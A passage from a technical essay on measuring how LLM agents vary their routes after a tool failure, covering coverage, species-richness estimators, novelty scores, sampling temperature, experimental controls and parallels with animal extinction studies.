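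Complete separation can also raise the total cost of a pair of paths. In one of Yallouz and Orda's examples, where every link fails with probability 0.01, a pair that shares one link has a total cost of 113, while a pair that shares two has a total cost of 23. A backup route that shares a very reliable resource with the original may therefore be better than a slow, fully separate one.

*FatPaths* (Besta, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), a study of data-centre networks, defines the count of disjoint paths between two points as the smallest number of links whose removal would cut every path up to a given length. The equivalent for an agent is the smallest number of resources whose failure would close every feasible route. If the company's four routes share nothing, the count is 4. If the API and the dashboard share a web server, it is 3. If all four need the same login service, it is 1, and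 an agent could have full coverage and still lose every route to one fault. The limit on length also excludes routes too long for the agent's budget.

The log often doesn't show which resources the routes share, so the evaluator can look for them in a test environment by switching off one resource at a time and running every route.

### When the agent knows only part of the environment

Coverage measures what an agent tried against everything it could have tried, including routes it couldn't have known about. An alternative is to judge each action against what the agent had already discovered. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, using a grid that the agent uncovers one cell at a time. Some cells contain tasks, and the agent has to complete certain tasks before others. It needs to *explore* by entering cells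 it hasn't seen, and to *exploit* by returning to a task it found earlier and can now complete.

At each step, the metric lists the places worth heading for:

| What the agent knows | Where it should go | How a mistake counts |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | An unseen cell | Exploration error |
| The final task is ready | The final task | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, and no reachable cell is unseen | A ready task | Exploitation error |
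| Other tasks are ready, and some reachable cells are unseen | Either | Both |

A move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any of these places. This rule would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two unseen areas, because every step brings it closer to one of them. The researchers therefore add a *stale score*, S = c + e + n, which they reset whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a task. Since the last reset, c is the number of loops the agent has closed, e counts its crossings of each link after the first two, and n counts its visits to each cell after the first two. When there are several places to go, a move that raises S is also an error. The allowance of two lets an agent walk into a dead end and back out without a penalty.

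The exploration error is the share of steps with such a mistake, counting only steps where exploring was a correct option. Across 13 models, the logarithm of this error explained 94.7% of the variation in success rates, while the exploitation error explained 0.6%. The first figure is high partly because the task requires an agent to find a goal before completing it. Models with the same success rate also behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every grid, but Gemini explored more in the second half of its runs.

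Some of the errors seem to come from poor record-keeping. When the harness gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a structured record of the cells and tasks it had seen, its exploration error fell from 0.172 to 0.030 and its success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. An agent that returns to a failed route may also have lost track of what it has tried.

If X and Y know about all five routes and can try any of them directly, returning to a failed route never brings them closer to an untried one. The basic rule then gives exploration errors of 5/6 for X and 3/6 for Y, the same as their route-level repeat rates. The metric is more informative when a new route takes preparation. For example, an agent that reads the company's documentation to learn how the finance bot works has moved closer to a new route, even though it hasn't tried one yet, so its coverage hasn't changed.

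Park and colleagues replaced all meaningful names in the grid with symbols, so that models couldn't guess where to look. When they restored the meaning in a set of cooking tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%. A company's tools usually have informative names, so an agent's exploration error on a symbolic grid may be a poor predictor of how it would search those tools. The researchers also caution against ranking agents by this error alone, because each agent's path determines which steps count.

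A simpler measure for such environments is the share of items on a prepared list that the agent finds. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) lets agents explore without a task and measures what share of the important states, objects and places they discover. For the small model Qwen3-4B, this share fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks. Training a model on tasks can evidently make it explore less, at least when it has no task.

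### Estimating routes nobody has listed

For an open-ended task, the evaluator may have no list of feasible routes. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from those they have seen. Their methods rely on rare species, because if they have seen many species only once, there are probably more to find.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 20 times from a fresh start and records only the first alternative it tries after the block. The attempts fall into six route classes, with counts of 9, 6, 2, 1, 1 and 1. *Good–Turing sample coverage* estimates the probability that the next run will use a class already in the sample:

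C = 1 − f₁/n = 1 − 3/20 = 0.85

where f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. To see why this works, take out each run in turn and ask whether its class appears in the other 19. For three of the 20 runs it doesn't, so about 15% of runs bring something new. With so few runs the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.11, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to nearly 1.

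Another estimator, *Chao1*, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of classes, including those not yet seen. Its bias-corrected form is

S = S_obs + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 6 + (3 × 2)/(2 × 2) = 7.5

where S_obs is the number of classes seen and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The agent would therefore be expected to use one or two more classes if the runs continued. Chao1 is best read as an estimate of the minimum, because very rare classes leave almost no trace in a small sample. The uncorrected version, S_obs + f₁²/(2f₂), gives 10.5 for the same data, which shows how little 20 runs can settle.

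Both estimates are very sensitive to rewordings, since a rewording that a judge wrongly splits off usually becomes a class with one member.

| Grouping of the 20 attempts | Classes seen | Sample coverage | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 0.85 | 7.5 |
| One attempt wrongly split from the largest class | 7 | 0.80 | 10 |
| Two of the single attempts merged | 5 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Every attempt in its own class, because the wordings differ | 20 | 0 | 210 |

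One doubtful attempt can move the estimate from 7.5 to 10, and comparing only text could suggest that the agent has 210 routes. The evaluator should recheck every single-member class before using either formula.

The formulas also assume independent draws from the same distribution, so they suit fresh starts but not successive attempts within a run. Suppose an agent tried each of the company's four feasible routes once in a single run. Every class would have one member, so the sample coverage would be 0 and Chao1 would estimate 4 + (4 × 3)/2 = 10 routes, although the agent had tried all four.

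Even with independent runs, the estimates describe the routes this agent would produce, not the routes that are feasible. If an agent tried the file export first in all 20 runs, its sample coverage would be 1 and the Chao1 estimate would be one class, even though the agent had covered only 1/4 of the feasible route set. The estimates can also overstate the size of the feasible set, because they count infeasible routes that the agent tends to try. A different prompt or temperature could change the estimates even if the environment stayed the same.

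To estimate the feasible set, the evaluator needs other sources of routes. One practical method is to pool routes from several different models and a few people, run each one to check that it works, and use the resulting list as F. Coverage measured against this list is an upper limit on true coverage, because any feasible route that nobody thought of is missing from the denominator.

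## Scoring the novelty of each new attempt

Unlike coverage and the effective number of routes, which describe a whole set of attempts, a novelty score describes a single attempt, so it can show when in a run an agent changed route. The score is undefined until the analyst specifies a reference set to compare the attempt against.

### Choosing the reference set

| Reference set | Question it answers |
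|---|---|
| The step that just failed | Did the agent do something other than repeat it? |
| All earlier attempts in the run | Is the agent still opening new routes? |
| The agent's own runs when nothing fails | Did the failure move the agent off its usual route? |
| Attempts by other agents or people | Is this an unusual way to do the task? |

The narrowest choice is to compare the new attempt only with the step that just failed. In *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025), a language model scores the step after each failure as 1 if the agent acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative, and 0 otherwise. This catches an immediate repeat but can miss a return to an older failure. For example, when Y's dashboard attempt failed, Y went back to the reporting API, which was a different tool but had already failed at attempt 4.

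Comparing each new attempt with every earlier one, including the query that first hit the block, avoids this problem. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls novelty within a run P-creativity (P for psychological) and novelty relative to documented human solutions H-creativity (H for historical), terms taken from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. It treats H-creativity as a special case of P-creativity, since an idea that is new to everyone must also be new to the agent. This holds only the first time the agent uses the idea. If it repeats an unusual route, the route is still unusual compared with what people do, but it is no longer new in the run.

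To tell whether a failure changed an agent's usual route, the analyst needs runs of the same task with nothing broken. Singh and colleagues collect such runs to find the assumptions a working solution relies on, such as a folder being writable, and then change the environment to break those assumptions. GPT-5.5 produced their runs, and other agents may usually take different routes, so a novelty score needs reference runs from the agent being tested. If Y sometimes opens the export file even when the database works, its third attempt was new only within that run.

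### New routes and nearest neighbours

The simplest score is 1 if an attempt's route class is not in the reference set, and 0 otherwise. A graded alternative is the distance to the nearest earlier attempt.

The graded score comes from *novelty search*, a method for evolving robot controllers that Lehman and Stanley introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). The method rewards a controller only for behaving differently from others, and ignores the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define the novelty of a behaviour x as its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

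ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i from 1 to k

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. Some versions add randomly chosen behaviours to the archive instead, according to *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020). A log of six attempts is short enough to keep in full.

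These are the scores for X and Y against all earlier attempts, including the first failed query. The distances are normalised edit distances on tool names, and k is 1.

| Attempt | X, new class | X, nearest distance | Y, new class | Y, nearest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
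| Mean | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Y's dashboard attempt scores 0.67 because it uses the same computing tool as the file export.

The choice of k matters a lot in a short run. With k = 3, Y's exact repeat of the API call would score 0.67 instead of 0, because its second and third nearest neighbours are both at distance 1. Averaging over all six earlier actions would raise the score to 0.83. Larger values of k make more sense in novelty search, which compares each robot with hundreds of others.

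Human judgements also favour the nearest neighbour. Bhushan and colleagues studied agents that write programs for competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning site. Three people scored 300 of the agents' solutions from 0 to 4 by how much each differed from the earlier ones in its run. Adjusting one numerical setting counted as 0, for example, and switching from a single model to a combination of several counted as 2. The researchers then compared automatic scores with these labels:

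| Automatic score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| Distance to the nearest earlier solution | 0.64 |
| Distance to the average of earlier solutions | 0.59 |
| Share of concepts not seen before | 0.51 |
| Mean distance to all earlier solutions | 0.50 |

The judge did best, but it has to read the whole history for every score. A smaller judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached only 0.54. The distances used text embeddings, so wording may have affected them.

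### What the order of attempts adds

The new-class scores add up to 1 for X and 3 for Y. Each total is one less than the agent's number of route classes, so it adds no information beyond that count. The sequences of scores, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 for X and 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 for Y, also show when each agent first left the failed route. X did so at its sixth attempt and Y at its third.

The total and the mean, like the diversity indices, would stay the same if X had opened the export file first. Its sequence would then be 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, as for an agent that tried one alternative and then went back to a route it had already seen fail. Analysts should therefore report the mean with the sequence, or at least with the number of the first attempt that opened a new route. If none of the six attempts opens a new route, they should record that number as "more than six".

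An agent that changes route late isn't necessarily slow to react, since X's earlier errors might have been too vague to rule out a temporary fault.

Novelty also tends to fall as a run goes on. Bhushan and colleagues found this in every agent they tested and in people, though agents' novelty fell faster. They also labelled the written reasoning of one agent, based on Qwen3-32B, and found that the share considering fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75% early in a run to about 25% by the end. In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to identify diseases from photographs of cassava leaves. It found an unusual approach by its fourth solution, then kept refining it while accuracy stayed the same for six solutions in a row.

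Refinement is often reasonable for those agents because they already have a working program. A blocked agent has nothing to refine, so a fall in novelty means it is either returning to failed routes or running out of new ones. Y still had the finance bot to try when it scored 0 at attempt 6.

### Rarity among other agents and people

When the reference set is a population, the analyst can score a route by how rare it is in that population. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) does this for a model's solutions to mathematical problems. A judge groups the solutions to each problem by their main idea, and solutions in small groups count as rare.

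One way to put rarity on a scale is

rarity = −log₂((m + 1) / (N + 1))

where N is the number of other runs and m is how many of them used the same route class. Adding 1 to each counts the new attempt itself, so that a route nobody else used doesn't get an infinite score. Take the 20 first alternatives from the coverage example, where the most common class had 9 attempts and three classes had one each. A new attempt in the most common class would score 1.07 bits, one in a class with a single earlier member would score 3.39, and one in an unseen class would score 4.39.

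These scores depend on which agents or people are in the reference set. A route that small models rarely find could be the first choice of larger ones, so the analyst has to list the members of the set and score every tested agent against the same set.

Bhushan and colleagues had between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions per competition, far too many for a judge to read each time. They therefore used embeddings to find the human solutions closest to each agent's, then asked GPT-5 to score the difference from 0 to 4. Before computing the embeddings, they had a model summarise the human and agent programs in the same way to reduce the effect of coding style.

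### Surprise given the earlier attempts

A fourth score measures how hard an attempt is to predict from the ones before it. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, developed one for sets of written answers and call it *progressive conditional surprise*. A separate language model θ reads the prompt p and then the answers r₁, r₂ and so on. The surprise of the k-th answer, in bits, is

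aₖ = −log₂ θ(rₖ | r₁, …, rₖ₋₁, p)

The model's surprise at each answer is divided by the answer's length in bytes. This score drops quickly as the model reads more answers if they repeat one another, and stays higher if they have little in common.

An answer's score depends on which answers come before it, so Khoriaty and colleagues average over many random orders. This works for independent answers, but it would hide that X changed route late. For a blocked agent, it is better to keep the original order and accept a noisier curve.

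Surprise also depends on wording. X's fifth attempt copies its first, so it should score close to zero, but its fourth attempt rewords the same failed query and could still score fairly high. The analyst also has to decide whether to include the results of calls in the scoring model's input. If the database's error message mentioned the export file, including that message would lower the surprise score of Y's switch to the file.

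Random text causes a more serious problem, because nothing makes it predictable. Khoriaty and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the surprise of the last answer by a coherence term, C = 2^(−h). Here h is the average surprise per byte when the model reads each answer without the others. With the model Qwen2.5-3B and sets of ten answers, they got these values:

| Set of answers | Surprise of the last answer (bits per byte) | After multiplying by coherence |
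|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.68 | 0.05 |
| Several kinds of text, words scrambled | 1.40 | 0.29 |
| Several kinds of text, coherent | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The correction moves random characters from first place to last, but scrambled text still scores higher than coherent text. With the older and smaller GPT-2 as the scoring model, coherent text scores higher, 0.26 to 0.19. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same scoring model and from sets with the same number of answers.

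Bhushan and colleagues decided against measuring surprise relative to what the agent currently remembers. If an agent tried a route, lost the record of it from its context and then tried it again, the repeat would look new. A separate scoring model that reads the full log avoids this problem.

### High scores for useless attempts

Any of these scores can reward an attempt that has nothing to do with the goal. If X had used attempt 5 to check the weather, that attempt would count as a new class at distance 1 from every earlier attempt, and X's mean novelty would double from 0.17 to 0.33.

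Novelty search has the same weakness. In an enclosed maze with misleading dead ends, Lehman and Stanley found that it produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit succeeded in only 3. After they removed two outer walls, novelty search succeeded in just 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could end up somewhere new just by wandering in a slightly different direction outside the maze. An agent with access to the internet or a full set of office software can do even more things that are new but irrelevant to its task.

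Bhushan and colleagues measured how much irrelevance can inflate a score by comparing programs written for one competition with human solutions to another. These programs were coherent but solved the wrong problem. Their H-creativity averaged 2.39, compared with 1.42 for GPT-5's programs on the competitions they were written for.

A rare route can also be relevant but bad, and people may avoid it because they know it works poorly. Among human medallists, H-creativity averaged 0.74 for gold, 0.52 for silver and 0.29 for bronze, so the better solutions were also more unusual. GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as the gold medallists, but only 21.25% of its runs produced a solution good enough for any medal.

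The usual safeguard is to score novelty only among attempts that are executable and relevant to the goal. Bhushan and colleagues score only programs that run and produce a valid result, and *Rewarding the Rare* gives extra weight in training only to rare solutions that are correct. Both rules are too strict for a blocked agent. Every attempt by X and Y failed, so these rules would leave no attempts to score.

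For blocked agents, an attempt can count as executable if it would have run without the block, and as relevant if the agent had good reason to think it could produce the sales total. This excludes checking the weather but allows a sensible guess that turns out to be wrong, such as looking in a mailbox that the staff handbook still lists. All of X's and Y's actual attempts meet both criteria, so their scores don't change.

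An attempt that fails the guard should score 0 and stay in the average. If the analyst dropped the weather check instead, X would have one new route in five attempts, for a mean of 0.20. That is higher than the 0.17 it got for repeating a query, so X would still gain from doing something irrelevant.

The guard doesn't show whether the agent invented a route or learned it in training. Opening an export file when a database fails is standard advice, and Y's model was probably trained on many versions of it. Bhushan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since models may have been trained on the public Kaggle solutions, and they suggest repeating the study with competitions released after the models' training data ends. For blocked agents, an experimenter could build an environment with unfamiliar tools, though the general idea of looking for a saved copy would still be familiar. This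 problem matters more for claims about creativity than for whether an agent replans, because an agent that switches to a well-known alternative has still changed its route.

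## Separating variety caused by the failure from variety caused by random sampling

A high score for diversity, coverage or novelty doesn't show that the failure caused the variety. An agent that picked routes at random would cover about as many as Y did, and random sampling can make an agent's route vary between runs even when nothing goes wrong.

### How temperature changes words and routes

At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score z. At temperature t, the probability of token i is

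pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / t)

At temperature t, the odds between two tokens are therefore their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/t. If one token is 9 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 81 times as likely at 0.5 and 3 times as likely at 2. Two equally likely tokens stay equally likely at any temperature above 0.

How a higher temperature affects an agent's route depends on which tokens have close alternatives. If only column names or layout do, it produces new wordings of one query. If the tool name does, or a word in the reasoning that commits the model to a plan, it produces new routes. If one token is far more likely than the rest at every step, neither the wording nor the route may change much. For example, if one tool name has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1 and another has 0.1%, the second would still come up in only about 3% of draws at temperature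 2.

Wording tends to change more than the route because wording depends on more tokens. Suppose one token selects the tool, and the database query that follows has 30 tokens. For each of these 31 tokens, the model has two options, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Chance of the usual tool | Chance of the usual query, word for word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 69% |
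| 1 | 90% | 4% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.02% |

This treats each token as an independent choice, which is a simplification, but Yagubyan's runs also varied more in their arguments than in the order of tools.

### What studies of temperature have found

Studies disagree about whether a higher temperature produces new ideas or only new words, partly because they count different things. The four studies below tested writing, conversation and programming, not agents whose tools had failed.

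In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave small models open-ended prompts, such as the opening of a story, and found that both the distance between embeddings of the answers and the entropy of their topics rose reliably with temperature. The increase was much smaller when the prompt used a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. The template also reduced variety at a fixed temperature of 1. On one set of short stories, the mean distance between Llama-3-8B's continuations was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it. Agents normally run with such a template, so the smaller increase is probably the better guide to their behaviour.

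In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini to infer a rule from examples and write it as a program. They counted two programs as the same hypothesis if both gave the same outputs for the same inputs, so writing the same idea differently did not add to the count. The number of distinct hypotheses rose with temperature up to about 1.33 and then levelled off.

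The plateau may be partly an artefact of *top-p sampling*, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw. The researchers switched it on at the two highest temperatures, 1.67 and 2, because many responses there no longer contained a usable program. This restored the programs but may also have removed some unusual hypotheses. Accuracy stopped improving at a lower temperature, about 1. When the model failed a problem at that temperature, its 32 hypotheses included only 7.89 distinct ones on average.

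Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, found no simple rise. They had three copies of a model talk to each other for 200 rounds without a task, at five temperatures from 0 to 2. They measured the difference in meaning between separate runs by embedding distance:

| Model | Growth in vocabulary, temperature 0 to 2 | Distance between runs at 0 | Distance between runs at 2 |
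|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 36-fold | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | 21-fold | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Much of the text at temperature 2 was close to gibberish, and an embedding model may place all gibberish close together. Within a run, the conversation generally moved furthest from its starting point at intermediate temperatures. Kong and colleagues also trained a model to produce more varied output, but the distance between runs increased only because each run repeated different nonsense.

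Their runs differed even at temperature 0, because each run gave the copies new names, which changed the rest of the conversation. An agent's context can also differ by accident between runs, for example in timestamps or temporary file names. Variety at temperature 0 is therefore not necessarily a response to the failure.

These results are compatible if raising the sampling temperature moderately adds some new ideas and raising it to an extreme makes the text incoherent. The temperature at which this happens would then depend on the model, the prompt and the measure.

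Even at the best setting, raising the temperature seems to be a weak way to find new approaches. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, compared it with GROOT, a method in which the model writes a tree of possible approaches to a problem, picks several different paths through it, and writes a solution for each path in response to a separate prompt. They tested both on 1,833 programming problems that the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had solved at most twice in 64 tries. With four programs per problem, GROOT solved 155 problems, while ordinary sampling solved 42, or 60 at temperature 1.5. They estimate that sampling at temperature 1.5 would need about 26 programs per problem to match GROOT.

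Raising the temperature did not close the gap. Of the temperatures tested, ordinary sampling did best at 1.5, where it solved 64 problems, and it solved 34 at 2.5. These counts measure solved problems, not different approaches, and planning may also help a model in ways besides increasing variety.

GROOT also allows separate temperatures for planning and writing programs. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2 increased the average number of solved problems from 146 to 169. Raising the writing temperature helped only up to 1; at 2, the average fell to 141. Gurung and colleagues conclude that temperature and planned variety complement each other. Most agents use a single temperature, so a setting that helps a blocked agent think of another route may also make it worse at carrying that route out.

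### A wider spread that has nothing to do with the failure

Suppose two more agents, S and T, each have three routes to a goal, and the experimenter blocks route 1. Agent T runs at a high temperature. The table gives the share of independent runs in which each agent chooses each route, before and after it sees the failure.

| | Route 1 (blocked) | Route 2 | Route 3 | Effective number, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
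| S, before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.23 |
| S, after | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| T, before | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.83 |
| T, after | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.83 |

T's route shares did not change after the failure, and it still chooses the blocked route half the time. But it has the higher effective number of routes after the failure, so an evaluator who looked only at spread would mistakenly call it more flexible.

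The *total variation distance* measures how far the shares moved:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of route i before and after. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they have no route in common. For S it is ½(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.6, so 60% of S's choices would have to change to turn one row into the other. For T it is 0.

Comparing only the effective numbers before and after can miss a change in the shares. If S's shares had changed from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its effective number would have stayed at 2.23, although the total variation distance would still be 0.6.

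The distance also doesn't show what kind of change took place. When S didn't choose route 1, it chose routes 2 and 3 in the ratio 67 to 33 before the failure and 56 to 44 after it. S mostly dropped the blocked route and kept roughly its old preference between the others. That is sensible, but it is evidence that S avoids a route that failed, not that it reconsidered its other options.

### Four controls

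The experimenter should first *resample without the failure* by repeating the task with nothing broken, from the same saved state and with the same sampling settings, and recording the first route in each run. These runs supply the "before" shares needed to tell S and T apart.

The next control is to *sweep the temperature*, repeating both sets of runs at several settings. Suppose S's shares in the table come from temperature 1, and a single token decides the route. The formula for temperature then gives:

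| Temperature | S before | S after | Effective number after | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.60, 0.38 | 2.15 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 2.57 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 0.19, 0.43, 0.38 | 2.85 | 0.33 |

Raising S's sampling temperature makes its routes after the failure more varied but less dependent on the failure. At temperature 2, S would have an effective number of 2.76 even without the failure, which is higher than its 2.57 after the failure at temperature 1. A shift that persists at low temperatures is therefore better evidence of the failure's effect than a wide spread at a high temperature. For models with a fixed temperature, the experimenter must rely on the other controls instead of a temperature sweep.

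The experimenter can *replace the error with a neutral result* to check whether the agent is reacting to the failure and not just to an extra call in its context. Gumaan did this with the message "Call recorded". If the shares change as much after the neutral result as after the error, knowing that the call failed probably isn't the cause. But the message isn't perfectly neutral, because an agent that needs a sales figure may notice that it didn't get one and treat this as a failure.

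It also helps to include a real error unrelated to the blocked route, such as a failed calendar lookup. Some agents may change what they are doing after any error, and this comparison would identify them.

The last control is to *change the goal while keeping the block*. Suppose the database is still offline, but the manager now wants the number of orders in the past hour. The company makes its file export overnight, so the export can't contain this number, but the reporting API and the dashboard can. An agent that chooses routes to suit the goal should avoid the export, but an agent with a fixed list of things to try after a database error would open it anyway.

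The new request should not mention or hint at any of the tools, or the agent could find the right one by matching words. Any change to a prompt may also shift the shares a little. The experimenter can measure this shift by rewording the original request without changing its meaning, and then check whether the new goal shifts the shares more.

In their simplest forms, the main explanations predict different results:

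| Explanation | Do the shares move after the error? | Do they move as far after a neutral result? | Do they move when the goal changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling alone | No | No | No |
| Reaction to an extra call in the context | Yes | Yes | No |
| Habit of switching after an error | Yes | No | No |
| Choice of a route that suits the goal | Yes | No | Yes |

A real agent may combine several of these, so the sizes of the shifts matter as well as whether they occur.

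### Testing whether the shares moved

Two samples nearly always differ a little, even if the failure had no effect. With 20 runs before the failure and 20 after it, the total variation distance between T's samples would average about 0.17 by chance alone.

A *permutation test* checks whether an observed distance is larger than chance would be likely to produce. Suppose S chose the three routes 14, 4 and 2 times in 20 runs before the failure, and 2, 10 and 8 times in 20 runs after it. The analyst pools the 40 runs, then shuffles the labels "before" and "after" among them many times, recalculating the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed 0.6. For these counts it is 0.0004, so chance alone would very rarely produce a distance this large.

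The analyst should shuffle labels between whole runs, not single attempts. If the runs start from several saved states, the analyst should shuffle labels only among runs from the same state. Otherwise, differences between the states could affect the result.

For the goal, a useful measure of dependence is the *mutual information* between goal G and route R:

I(G; R) = H(R) − H(R | G)

H(R) is the entropy of the routes with both goals pooled, and H(R | G) is the average entropy within each goal. The difference is the part of the variety that goes with the goal. Suppose an agent chose these first routes after the database failed:

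| Goal | File export | Reporting API | Dashboard page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly total | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Orders in the past hour | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The pooled entropy is 1.58 bits and the average entropy within a goal is 1.37 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.22 bits. Only around 14% of the variety is associated with the goal, and the rest occurs between runs with the same goal.

Mutual information is also above 0 by chance in small samples. Shuffling the goal labels among these 40 runs would give about 0.04 bits on average, and subtracting this gives a fairer estimate of 0.18 bits. The maximum for two equally common goals is 1 bit, which would mean that the goal could always be identified from the route.

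### The same problem in animal experiments

Psychologists have a similar dispute about animals. When an animal stops getting food for a response, a procedure called *extinction*, its behaviour usually becomes more varied. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) call this the best-established generalisation about variation, and cite studies of pigeons, rats and people. They also warn that the increase is hard to interpret, because training and extinction differ in several ways, including the animal's expectations of food and its rate of response.

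*Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. The researchers gave six rats a row of five levers, of which only the middle one produced condensed milk. They then stopped the milk and moved the rats to a chamber with a different smell and different lights. They measured the spread of presses with the *U-value*, the Shannon entropy of the levers' shares of presses, in bits. U rose in all six rats, from a range of 0.1–1.3 bits to 1.1–2 bits. The effective number of levers therefore rose from 1.1–2.5 to 2.1–4.

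However, when the researchers returned the rats to the first chamber, still without milk, their presses became less varied again. The change of chamber may therefore have caused some of the variety that the loss of milk seemed to explain. An agent experiment has the same flaw if the runs with a failure also differ from the runs without one in their prompt or history.

Another common form of U divides the entropy by log₂ n, where n is the number of available options. It is 0 if the animal uses only one option and 1 if it uses all of them equally. With five routes, U is 0.28 for X and 0.83 for Y.

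Nergaard and Holth (2020) point out in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* that U does not measure unpredictability. An animal that strictly alternates between two levers has a U of 1, although an observer could predict every press. An agent that cycles through the file export, the API and the dashboard in a fixed order would also score highly. To detect such patterns, *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task* compares the complexity of a mouse's choice sequence with that of 1,000 random sequences of the same length.

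The main dispute is whether animals can learn to be variable. Neuringer and Jensen argue in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* that animals can learn this, just as they can learn to press harder or in a particular place. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that reward variation. Under a "lag 5" rule, for example, a pigeon gets food only if its latest sequence of pecks differs from each of the previous five. Pigeons vary their sequences a great deal under such rules. They repeat themselves more in the usual control condition, called *yoking*, where food comes on the same schedule as under the rule, whatever they peck. The amount and timing of the food therefore can't explain most of the variation.

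Nergaard and Holth accept these results but not the conclusion. Under the lag rule, a pigeon that repeats a recent sequence gets no food, so every recent sequence undergoes a short period of extinction, and extinction itself produces variation. The yoked pigeon can repeat one sequence and still get food, so the control matches the amount of food but not the failures that follow repetition. In their view, the pigeon learns and abandons a series of particular responses without ever learning to be variable as such.

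They also argue that variability doesn't behave like other things animals learn. Delays before a reward usually weaken learning. But in one experiment with pigeons, a forced two-second pause after each peck raised the share of sequences that met the rule from under 32% to about 75%. Neuringer's explanation is that remembering earlier pecks makes it harder to peck at random, and the pause makes those pecks harder to remember.

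Some evidence is also a problem for Nergaard and Holth's account. In one lag 5 session, pigeons earned food for every sequence, so there was no extinction to keep them varying. Nergaard and Holth reply that pigeons under lenient rules sometimes settle into a fixed cycle of sequences, which satisfies the rule without any randomness.

The dispute is relevant to agents because developers may have trained a model on tasks in which repeating a failed call never worked, much as repetition is never rewarded under the lag rule. That training could teach the model to do something different after any error, or to use a particular alternative for each kind of error, and these two habits could produce similar logs. Runs without a failure are a flawed control whether or not models learn like pigeons. They resemble yoking because they leave out the errors that might trigger a learned habit. We therefore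 also need the neutral result, the unrelated error and the change of goal.

### From spread to goal pursuit

A wide spread of routes alone does not show that an agent pursues a goal. Agent T had the wider spread but ignored the failure. A shift in routes after the failure is better evidence because random sampling alone doesn't explain it, but a habit of switching tools after an error would produce the same shift.

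A change of route when only the goal changes is stronger evidence, but it also has a simpler possible explanation. The agent may have learned to associate certain requests with certain tools, without working out which tool would help. An experimenter can make this less likely by using unfamiliar tools that the agent must learn about from their documentation.

Without these controls, Y's four route classes could be a response to the failures, a habit or the result of a high temperature.

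A narrow spread of routes does not refute goal pursuit either. Suppose an agent always opens the file export when it needs the quarterly total and always calls the API when it needs the past hour's orders. Its route varies only with its goal, so its effective number of routes is 1 for each goal, the lowest possible value. But the mutual information between goal and route is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two goals.

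An agent may also have good reasons to try few routes. One alternative may be clearly better than the rest, or the others may need permissions that the agent doesn't have. If it asks the manager for access and waits for an answer, its log will contain no new route to the sales total, even though asking may be the best way to get it.

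## Checking whether a wider spread goes with better recovery

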